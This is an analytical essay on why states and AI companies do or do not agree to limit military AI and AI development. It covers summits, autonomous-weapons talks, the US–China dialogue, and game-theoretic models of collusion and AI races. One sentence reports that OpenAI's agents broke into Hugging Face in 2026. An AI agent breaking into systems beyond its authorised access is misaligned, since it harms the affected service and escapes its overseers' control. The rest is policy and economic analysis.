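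A larger group of governments has discussed military AI at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action".

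The new US administration's general dislike of international rules on AI probably explains the American change of position better than any new difficulty in detecting cheats. Verification had not become noticeably harder in the 17 months between the summits, and neither document provided for inspections.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Its operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Only some of these weapons use AI.

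Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

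The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

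Russia seems to have resisted hardest. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. Observers and former military officials cited in the report think states should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus forum. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in 1997. Such a process would let willing governments agree on strict rules, but the countries that most want autonomous weapons could stay out.

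### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one dialogue on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start another, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in the United States that September, alongside trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

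At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 28 September that China was willing to continue the talks. He also stressed that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

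The incident channel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding without slowing either side down. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents to a domestic system, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. He thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

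In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

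It is unclear how much weight this agreement deserves. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks mentions it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi says only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The word "major" is also vague, so a commander who personally orders an operation and then lets thousands of drones choose their own targets might still comply.

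Trump separately announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about their content or when negotiations would begin. The two governments scheduled another session of the dialogue for 27 November.

### What could explain the record

Governments have accepted far more restrictions on civilian AI than on military AI. But most of the civilian restrictions bind companies, and friendly governments agreed on them. The United States and China have not agreed to binding limits on each other's civilian AI either. Their two most specific promises to each other are about military use, and both are easy to make and hard to check.

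Concern for relative position would explain this record, but so would two other obstacles. Governments may be willing to accept limits on military AI but unable to verify compliance. Or they may not want limits, because they find the weapons useful and think the danger is small. What would persuade a government to accept a limit it has refused depends on which explanation is correct.

| What changes | If it fears losing position | If it fears undetected cheating | If it sees little benefit |
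|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors gain a reliable method that reveals no secrets | Still refuses | Accepts | Still refuses |
| Negotiators divide the gains more evenly | Accepts | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| An accident shows that the danger is larger than it thought | Accepts if the benefit now exceeds its loss | Accepts only if the benefit outweighs the risk of cheating | Accepts |

A government can have more than one of these reasons, so a single change may not be enough. A cap on very large AI data centres would be a fairly good test of which reason matters most, because satellites can detect the buildings and their power supplies. If the United States or China refused such a cap but accepted one that allowed it more sites, concern about its relative position would look like the main obstacle. If it refused any cap at all, lack of interest would be a more likely explanation.

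In the talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Rivalry between the two doesn't explain this shared opposition, because a treaty can't leave each behind the other. Each may fear losing ground to a third country such as China, or to states that could never have built the weapons. Each may also expect the other to cheat, or both armies may just want the weapons.

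Ukraine may be the most useful case because it is fighting Russia and could not easily inspect Russian drones, which gives it good reason to worry about both cheating and military position. Yet it was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This suggests that difficulty with verification does not by itself make a state refuse. However, Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the proposal, in which case it gave up nothing by supporting it and may have pleased its European partners. If other states wrote a treaty outside the consensus forum and Russia stayed out, Ukraine's decision on whether to join would be better evidence.

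The ban on blinding lasers also suggests that verification is not the whole explanation. Parties to the same convention adopted the ban in 1995 without setting up an inspection system. Armies had not come to depend on these weapons, so governments had little reason to cheat and not much to lose if someone else did. The pledge on human control of nuclear weapons may be similar, since neither the United States nor China had shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to use them.

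The Shenzhen pledge would be a better test if the two governments wrote it down and defined "major". Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A strict requirement for human approval would slow those decisions, so China would be giving up an advantage it wants. Bessent insisted that the pledge had nothing to do with competition, which may be why the two governments could agree to it.

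The American government's statements and policies are more direct evidence that it cares about relative position. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The concern is probably not just rhetoric, because restricting chip sales costs American companies money, though politicians may also find it easier to blame China than to admit that they dislike regulation.

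Experts differ on how an American lead in AI affects the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve talks, although Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, emphasised that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. The two views are compatible, because a leader that feels secure may agree to talk while a follower that expects to overtake it still refuses a deal that would keep it behind.

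### The case for cooperation between rivals

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt. One country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for others, although the developer can keep others out. They conclude that both countries should cooperate because they can gain more together than alone.

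Several countries can use the same AI model at once, and its owner can keep others from using it. Economists usually call goods with these properties club goods. They can appear in many different games, so these properties alone don't make the situation a stag hunt. It is a stag hunt only if each government prefers mutual restraint to racing while its rival holds back. A government may prefer to race because two countries can't both have the stronger army, even if they use the same model.

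Babic and Wong have a better argument about mistakes. Poor communication could lead each side to overestimate the threat from the other, or to deploy AI recklessly in a conflict. If those dangers are large enough, the competition may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also shows it. The remaining problem would be trust, which the incident channel could help build. A government that prefers mutual restraint has no reason to promise it and then race, so its rival can take the promise more seriously than it could in a prisoner's dilemma.

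Rivals can also cooperate on narrower projects without settling which game describes their rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues give several examples. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another to reduce uncertainty. Rivals have also split the costs of projects too expensive for one country, such as the International Space Station.

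Technical work on AI safety can be riskier than these examples suggest. It may make dangerous systems more capable everywhere, since some safety methods, such as training models on human feedback, also improve performance. It may also help a rival more than it helps the leader, which is the relative-gains problem. Tests of whether a model can assist with biological or nuclear weapons may expose secret information, and a hostile partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software.

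Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research against these risks and concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. They did not compare the benefits of each area or claim to have found the best ones. Choosing these two areas makes sense if governments care about their position relative to rivals, because knowing how to check a limit does not strengthen either side's military.

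In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped progress on arms control. A similar project for AI could look for a way to show that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing what it has trained. If it succeeded, governments could no longer refuse a limit on the grounds that it is too hard to check.

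## Can companies gain from slowing down together, or do they care about rank too?

Companies have a large advantage over states when they try to restrain one another, because an authority above them can punish cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, a developer that broke the restraint gained an extra 2 + 3r in the first year. If the developers care only about the gap between them (r = 1), no threat of renewed racing can deter cheating, but a fine can, because only the cheat pays it. Any fine above 5 is enough in that case, and any fine above 2 is enough if they care only about profit (r = 0).

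However, a court will penalise a company only for breaking a limit that the law recognises. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a private pact to pause. Court enforcement is therefore an advantage mainly for rules that a government imposes on every developer.

### Why a slowdown could pay

Losing usually harms a company less than it can harm a state. In the example based on Powell's model, state B refused a deal worth 3 units if it thought there was more than a 13 per cent chance that its rival would use the deal to conquer it and take everything. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but its engineers can find other jobs and its shareholders lose no more than they invested. If B were a company and a stronger competitor could take at most half its business, B would sign as long as it put the chance of that at no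 more than about 26 per cent.

An investor with equal stakes in two competing developers cares about their total profit, not which of them earns it, which amounts to an r of −1. Such an investor would welcome a slowdown that cost one developer 2 units and saved the other 5. But shareholders can act on this preference only if they have enough votes or a seat on the board, and the founders who run a company may own nothing in its competitor.

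A slower pace would also save money on training. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, presents this as an accusation. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers and the government to "pace the frontier". The article argues that frontier developers lose money because each has to match the others' spending on training and expansion, and that pacing would let them all cut back without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue.

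This opinion piece gives no estimate of the savings and no direct evidence that Amodei wants them. But if it is right about the costs, a slowdown could leave every leading developer richer, which is what a positive-sum agreement requires. The savings would last only as long as outsiders stayed behind, and the article describes cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek as a serious competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

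Companies in the same industry also share a reputation, so an accident at one can drive customers away from all of them and bring new rules for everyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei responded by proposing regulation of all American frontier developers, including his own company.

A shared reputation isn't enough to make companies careful. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 6 units and reduces the expected cost of accidents by 5 units for each of two developers. Neither would run the test alone, because it would pay 6 to save itself 5. If both run it, each pays 6 and saves 10. Both therefore gain from an agreement to test, but each gains more by skipping its own test while the other complies. The shared benefit is smaller if customers frightened by one company's accident move to the other.

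Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point to two industries that have tried to regulate themselves. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. Askell and her co-authors suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care has no such backing. If they are right, companies may set up a scheme because they share a reputation, but they need an outside authority to make it work.

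### When cooperation is more likely

The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that many AI companies wanted to develop their systems responsibly but might cut corners if they expected others to do so. In their model, a company weighs four outcomes by how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. If p is that probability, the company cooperates when

p × (value of mutual restraint) + (1 − p) × (value of restraint alone)

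is greater than

p × (value of racing alone) + (1 − p) × (value of mutual racing).

The company is therefore more likely to cooperate if it becomes more confident that the other will too. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by holding back alone, gain less by racing while the other holds back, or fare worse if both raced.

In the earlier stag hunt, a developer with r = 0 would choose restraint only if it saw at least a 25 per cent chance that the other would cooperate. If customers rewarded caution enough to raise the payoff for showing restraint alone from 0 to 0.5, the required chance would fall to about 14 per cent.

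Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which have good reason to reach the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. This suggests the danger of such a race comes partly from AI being a young industry, although they also thought AI would be harder to regulate because its risks are difficult to measure.

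Their advice included correcting misconceptions that hinder cooperation, such as "an unwarranted focus on relative gains". But their own analysis of a race assumes that each company prefers first place to second and second to third. If profits do depend on the order in which companies finish, a company has good reason to watch its rank. That focus is unwarranted only if the company could earn as much in second place, or if it gives up profit to finish first.

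More recent work has looked for ways for companies to cooperate without slowing down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, but warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial projects. Such cooperation should worry companies that care about rank less than a pause would, since a shared test need not change who is ahead.

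### What concern for rank does to profits

How much companies gain from colluding depends on what they want. Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they agree to make 3 units each, the price is 6 and each earns 18, which maximizes their combined profit. Without an agreement, each chooses the output that brings it the most profit given what the other makes. They then make 4 units each, the price is 4 and each earns 16, so the agreement raises each company's profit by 2.

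Each company also has an incentive to break the agreement. If one keeps to 3 units, the other can make 4.5 and earn 20.25, while the first company's profit falls to 13.5.

Now suppose each company wants only to earn more than the other. Its lead is the price multiplied by the difference in output. If the companies make x and y units, the first company's lead is

(12 − x − y)(x − y) = (12x − x²) − (12y − y²).

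The first company controls only the first bracket, which is largest when x is 6, so it makes 6 units whatever the other does. The other company reasons the same way, so the price falls to zero and both earn nothing.

An agreement would now be worth far more money, because each company would earn 18 instead of nothing. But neither wants it, because they would earn the same as each other with or without it. If one company kept to 3 units, the other would still make 6. The company making 6 would earn 18, the same as under the agreement, but its rival would earn only 9.

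Most companies presumably fall between these extremes. In the table below, the value of the agreement to a company is its own extra profit minus r times the rival's equal extra profit. The last column gives the discount factor needed to keep the agreement if cheating would end it for good.

| Weight r | Output of each | Price | Profit of each without an agreement | Value of the agreement to each | Discount factor needed |
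|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 14.28 | 2.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 7.11 | 2.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (impossible) |

If the companies care somewhat about rank, the agreement is worth more to them, because without it they would fight a more expensive price war. The agreement still gets harder to keep as r rises, but more slowly than in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff from mutual racing stayed the same.

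In AI, output could stand for the computing power that each developer puts into new models. But an AI slowdown could affect people outside the industry differently from an agreement to limit output. Customers lose from the output agreement because they pay 6 instead of 4 and buy less, which is why competition law forbids such deals. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is bad for companies but mostly good for customers, while a race to the bottom on safety can also harm the public. A slowdown could therefore benefit the public even if it also raised profits.

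### Will managers pay to win?

Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, tested whether people with business training would give up profit to beat a competitor. Their 1,016 subjects came from two American business schools and one in Argentina. Most were MBA students, and almost all had full-time work experience. Each played the marketing manager of an invented company, Big Guys, and chose a high or low price for a new product after seeing a profit forecast. One version mentioned no competitor. In a "harm" version, the low price would cause the competitor a heavy loss. In a "beat" version, the competitor made a profit at either price, but Big Guys earned more than the competitor only at the low price.

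| Version | Five-year profit at the low price | Five-year profit at the high price | Chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor mentioned | $40m | $80m | 14% of 65 |
| Harm | $40m; competitor loses $100m | $80m; competitor earns $40m | 34% of 139 |
| Beat | $40m; competitor earns $20m | $80m; competitor earns $160m | 60% of 60 |

The low price cost Big Guys $40 million in every version. In both versions with a competitor, it also left that competitor $140 million worse off than the high price would, so a manager should choose it at any r above about 0.29. Although the threshold was the same in both, subjects chose the low price much more often in the beat version, probably because Big Guys had to give up profit to finish first there, while in the harm version it came out ahead at either price. Many subjects may have cared more about being ahead than about the size of the gap.

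Not all the follow-ups support that interpretation. When the forecast covered 20 years instead of five, 45 per cent chose the low price in the harm version and only 30 per cent in the beat version, and Armstrong and Collopy could not explain the drop. Their experiments are better evidence that some people will give up profit for rank than of what kind of rank they want.

Subjects might have chosen the low price because they expected a weakened competitor to mean higher profits later. To rule this out, Armstrong and Collopy asked other subjects to compare the past records of two managers and decide which one deserved promotion. Of 76 subjects who saw the harm figures, 40 per cent chose the manager who had earned less, even though the instructions said that all the competitors had survived. In another version, the two managers' divisions also ended with almost the same market value, so they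 differed only in the profit earned along the way. In that version, 43 per cent of 167 subjects chose the less profitable manager.

The share of subjects choosing the less profitable option rose with management education, from 38 per cent among those with the least to 55 per cent among those with the most, although Armstrong and Collopy warn that the groups differed in other ways. One subject, who had worked for an international consulting firm, wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

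These were classroom decisions about an imaginary company, and a real manager who gave up $40 million in profit would have to justify it. But Armstrong and Collopy also describe a 1967 experiment by David Messick and Warren Thorngate that used real money. Two players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 2 and the other got 1. This is a stag hunt, and competing against a cooperative partner makes sense only if r is above about 0.86. When players saw only their own earnings, about a third competed. When they also saw the other player's earnings, almost 90 per cent of their last 20 choices were competitive.

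Some of that may have been distrust, since competing is the best reply to a partner who competes. Still, showing people their rival's score made a large difference. AI developers see one another's scores all the time, in published test results and user numbers, so they are closer to the players who saw their rival's score.

The evidence from real companies is weaker. Armstrong and Collopy used the economist Robert Lanzillotti's interviews at 20 large American companies, conducted mostly between 1948 and 1951, to rate each company's pricing goals from 1 (only profit) to 11 (only greater market share). Companies that cared more about market share earned a lower return on investment in 1947–55 (a correlation of −0.43) and in three later periods up to 1982 (−0.37 to −0.45). All four companies that pursued only profit were still in business in 1994, while four of the six that pursued only market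 share had failed.

Differences between industries may explain much of this correlation. DuPont and Union Carbide, both chemical companies, were at the profit end of the scale, while a grocery chain, a meat packer and a steelmaker were near the other end. The correlation was even stronger in 1938–46, before the interviews. Armstrong and Collopy took this as evidence that poor results in the 1950s had not driven companies to chase market share, but the same pattern would also appear if some industries were simply less profitable than others. *Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2006) later described 12 more studies that supported the claim that competitor-oriented goals are harmful.

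If they are right, companies that sacrifice profit for rank would tend to run out of money, which should limit concern for rank. An AI developer can put this off for as long as investors cover its losses. Its investors may also see an early lead as the way to later profit. In that case, chasing rank is part of a plan to make money, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether the plan is sensible.

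### Acting like a rank-seeker without wanting rank

Owners who want only profit may still pay their managers to chase sales. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who first decide how much their managers' pay will depend on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then choose how much to produce. A manager rewarded for sales gives less weight to costs and produces more, and the other manager, knowing this, produces less.

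The effect works through costs, so the earlier example must include them. Suppose each unit costs 3 to make and the price is 15 minus total output, which leaves the profit from every combination of outputs unchanged. If one owner pays its manager entirely for sales while the other pays for profit, the first company makes 6 units and the second makes 3. Their profits are 18 and 9, instead of 16 each.

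The second owner can do the same. In equilibrium, each manager's pay puts a weight of 0.8 on sales and 0.2 on profit, and each company makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, the same as in the table at r = 0.5. Neither owner minds the other's profit, but each has hired a manager who acts as if the rival's profit counted against the company, with half the weight of the company's own profit.

This depends on companies competing by choosing quantities. If they sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners will discourage their managers from pursuing sales, because a manager who keeps prices high encourages the competitor to raise its own. Sklivas (1987) found much the same in both cases. AI developers compete in both ways, since they commit to computing capacity well in advance and also set prices for models that differ somewhat. The theory therefore doesn't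 settle whether their owners should want aggressive managers.

The theory has not matched actual pay very well either. Bloomfield, in a University of Chicago thesis, points out that a sales bonus can influence a competitor only if the company credibly discloses it, and that earlier research had not shown companies using bonuses this way. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, compared the theory with pay data and could not confirm its predictions, although most managers in the data earned more when profits rose.

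Copying can have an even stronger effect than pay. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, considers companies that imitate the most profitable one among them and occasionally try something new. In the earlier example, two companies with no costs each make 4 units and earn 16. If one tries making 5, the price falls to 3, so it earns 15 and the other earns 12. It earns less than before but more than its rival, so the rival copies it and both earn 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and the other earns 5, and once the other copies that too, both earn nothing.

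Cutting back doesn't spread in the same way. If one company cuts from 5 units to 4 while the other stays at 5, the first company's profit rises from 10 to 12. But the other company's profit rises to 15, so nobody copies the cut. In the long run, the companies end up where two companies that cared only about rank would, even though each only imitated success.

According to Friedman, Huck and colleagues, the mistake is overlooking that prices fall when everyone produces more. They report that people in laboratory markets often behave this way when they can see others' output and profits but not how the market works. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed that in theory even a tiny difference in costs undermines the zero-profit result, but in their experiments it was still a good predictor.

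AI developers know more about their market than these subjects did, and many of them have no profits to copy. They can still copy what seems to have worked for the leader, such as a larger training run, without asking whether it would have worked if everyone had done it. A developer that does this would appear to care about rank, but it might readily agree to a joint limit once somebody pointed out how much the copying was hurting it.

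### Racing for a prize

Companies can also compete for rank because the market rewards it. Economists use the term "rank-order tournament" for a contest that rewards competitors according to the order in which they finish. A patent race is an extreme case, because the first inventor gets a legal right to stop the others from using the invention.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Working at a normal pace costs 10 and hurrying costs 30. Each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same pace, but a developer that hurries alone wins 80 per cent of the time. If both work at a normal pace, each expects to make 40. A developer that hurries alone expects to make 50, so both hurry, and each then expects to make only 20.

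Although these developers care a great deal about finishing first, an agreement to slow down would double their expected profit, because it would save each of them 20 without changing their chances. Two developers at r = 1 would see no benefit in it. Wanting rank for the sake of a prize is therefore a much smaller obstacle to restraint than wanting it for its own sake.

Whether developers hurry depends less on the size of the prize than on the difference between first and second place. If the loser gets 60 instead of nothing, hurrying raises a developer's expected prize by only 12 and still costs 20, so neither developer hurries, even without an agreement. With these numbers, developers race only when first place is worth at least about 67 more than second.

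Patent races are an imperfect guide to AI. Askell and colleagues note that patent races speed up innovation but duplicate effort, which also seems true of several companies training similar models. However, an AI developer usually cannot stop a competitor from reaching the same capability by another route, and a late entrant can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. AI competition may also have no finish line. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead instead of reaching a particular goal first. Research they cite suggests that such races tend to produce one dominant company. A leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Companies that are almost level should find it hardest to slow down on their own, so they may have the most to gain from an agreement.

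### What the leader gets for leading

The advantage of being first rather than second in AI depends partly on what a company gains by leading. The usual candidates are capital, customers, chips and researchers.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated and call for antimonopoly rules. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, summarise the reasoning behind such warnings before disputing it. On this reasoning, leading companies can raise enough money for training runs that competitors would not dare to match. They then offer the resulting models cheaply or free, attract huge numbers of users, and use their data to improve the next model.

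Investors have put money into the companies near the front, and value some of them at more than half a trillion dollars, but they may be responding to the skill that put those companies there rather than to their rank. Several competitors have also raised very large sums at the same time, which would be odd if investors cared only about first place. A follower may also need less money. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers of open models, which anyone can download, have consistently matched the frontier of about six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. If that continues, a leader's extra capital buys it a fairly short advantage.

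One of the two claims in the argument about customers is that users supply data that makes the next model better. This was more convincing before late 2024, because developers were then improving their models mostly by training them on more human-produced data. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, so engineers who build good practice environments matter more than a large stock of user data.

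The other claim is that customers prefer the best model. Some surely do, and they bring in revenue whether or not their data is useful. But unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it, so customers have less reason to all use the same one. Even social networks can lose their users quickly, as MySpace did after Facebook arrived. Customers who don't need the best model can often use one from a few months behind for free.

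The claim that rank itself attracts chips and researchers rests more on reasoning than on data. Askell and colleagues say only that if hardware or research talent becomes scarce, a company that gets hold of it early has an advantage. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave both markets out of their analysis, although they mention that Google's own chips have challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly. A chip maker has an obvious reason to sell to whoever pays most or orders first, so a leader may get more chips only because it has more money. Researchers may want to work on the most capable model, but they may prefer a larger share in a smaller company. The best evidence that rank itself matters would be engineers and chip deliveries moving to a new leader soon after it took the lead, without a difference in pay or price to explain the move.

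## What do models of an AI race predict when the winner takes everything?

In the example of two developers competing for a prize of 100, hurrying cost them only money. Models of AI races add the possibility that an AI built in a hurry causes a disaster for everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

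A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking therefore pays when

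s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula but write the lead as Δ instead of D.

With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70 per cent at e = 1, 40 per cent at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.3. At e = 1, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would be tempted to cut its own to 0.2 and win, since a 20 per cent chance of success is better than none. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3. It then wins, and all of the 70 per cent risk comes from the precautions it gave up to stay ahead.

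### Enmity and relative gains

Enmity, e, works like the relative-gains weight r. Suppose a safe AI is worth 1 to every team, and the team that builds it also gains an advantage of 1 over the others. A losing team's utility, 1 − e, is then its own gain of 1 minus e times its rival's advantage.

However, a team can have a high e without minding its rival's gain. Suppose a safe AI earns the winner 1 and the loser v. A company that cares only about profit (r = 0) has an e of 1 − v. If the winner takes the whole market, v is 0 and the company's e is 1, so it will take the same risks as a state that considers its rival's victory no better than a disaster.

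Concern for rank makes a large difference if second place is worth something. Suppose the loser earns 0.7. A company with no concern for rank (r = 0) then has an e of 0.3, and a lead of 0.3 is enough to remove the risk of disaster. For a company with r = 0.5, winning is worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and losing is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Losing is worth about 31 per cent as much as winning, so e is about 0.69. In the same market and with the same lead, two such companies would face a 57 per cent risk of disaster.

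### Information and the number of teams

Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team draws its capability at random. They consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and each team knows every team's. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the largest possible lead equals the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

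| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see another team close behind. Knowing every team's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability varies little, but more dangerous when capability varies a lot.

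Extra teams usually add to the risk because they narrow the gap between the top two. With these capabilities, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability varies widely. If it runs from 0 to 4 and e is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

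Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, build trust and work on joint projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less, which would help even if the teams still disliked each other.

### When a disaster is worse than losing

At e = 1, a team in this model considers a disaster no worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, concerns two states that might build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

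Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Four quantities determine what they do:

- the leader's lead, Δ, on a scale where racing is worth 0.15
- the winner's advantage, W, which does the same job as e, since the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W
- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
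- uncertainty, σ, which makes the lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

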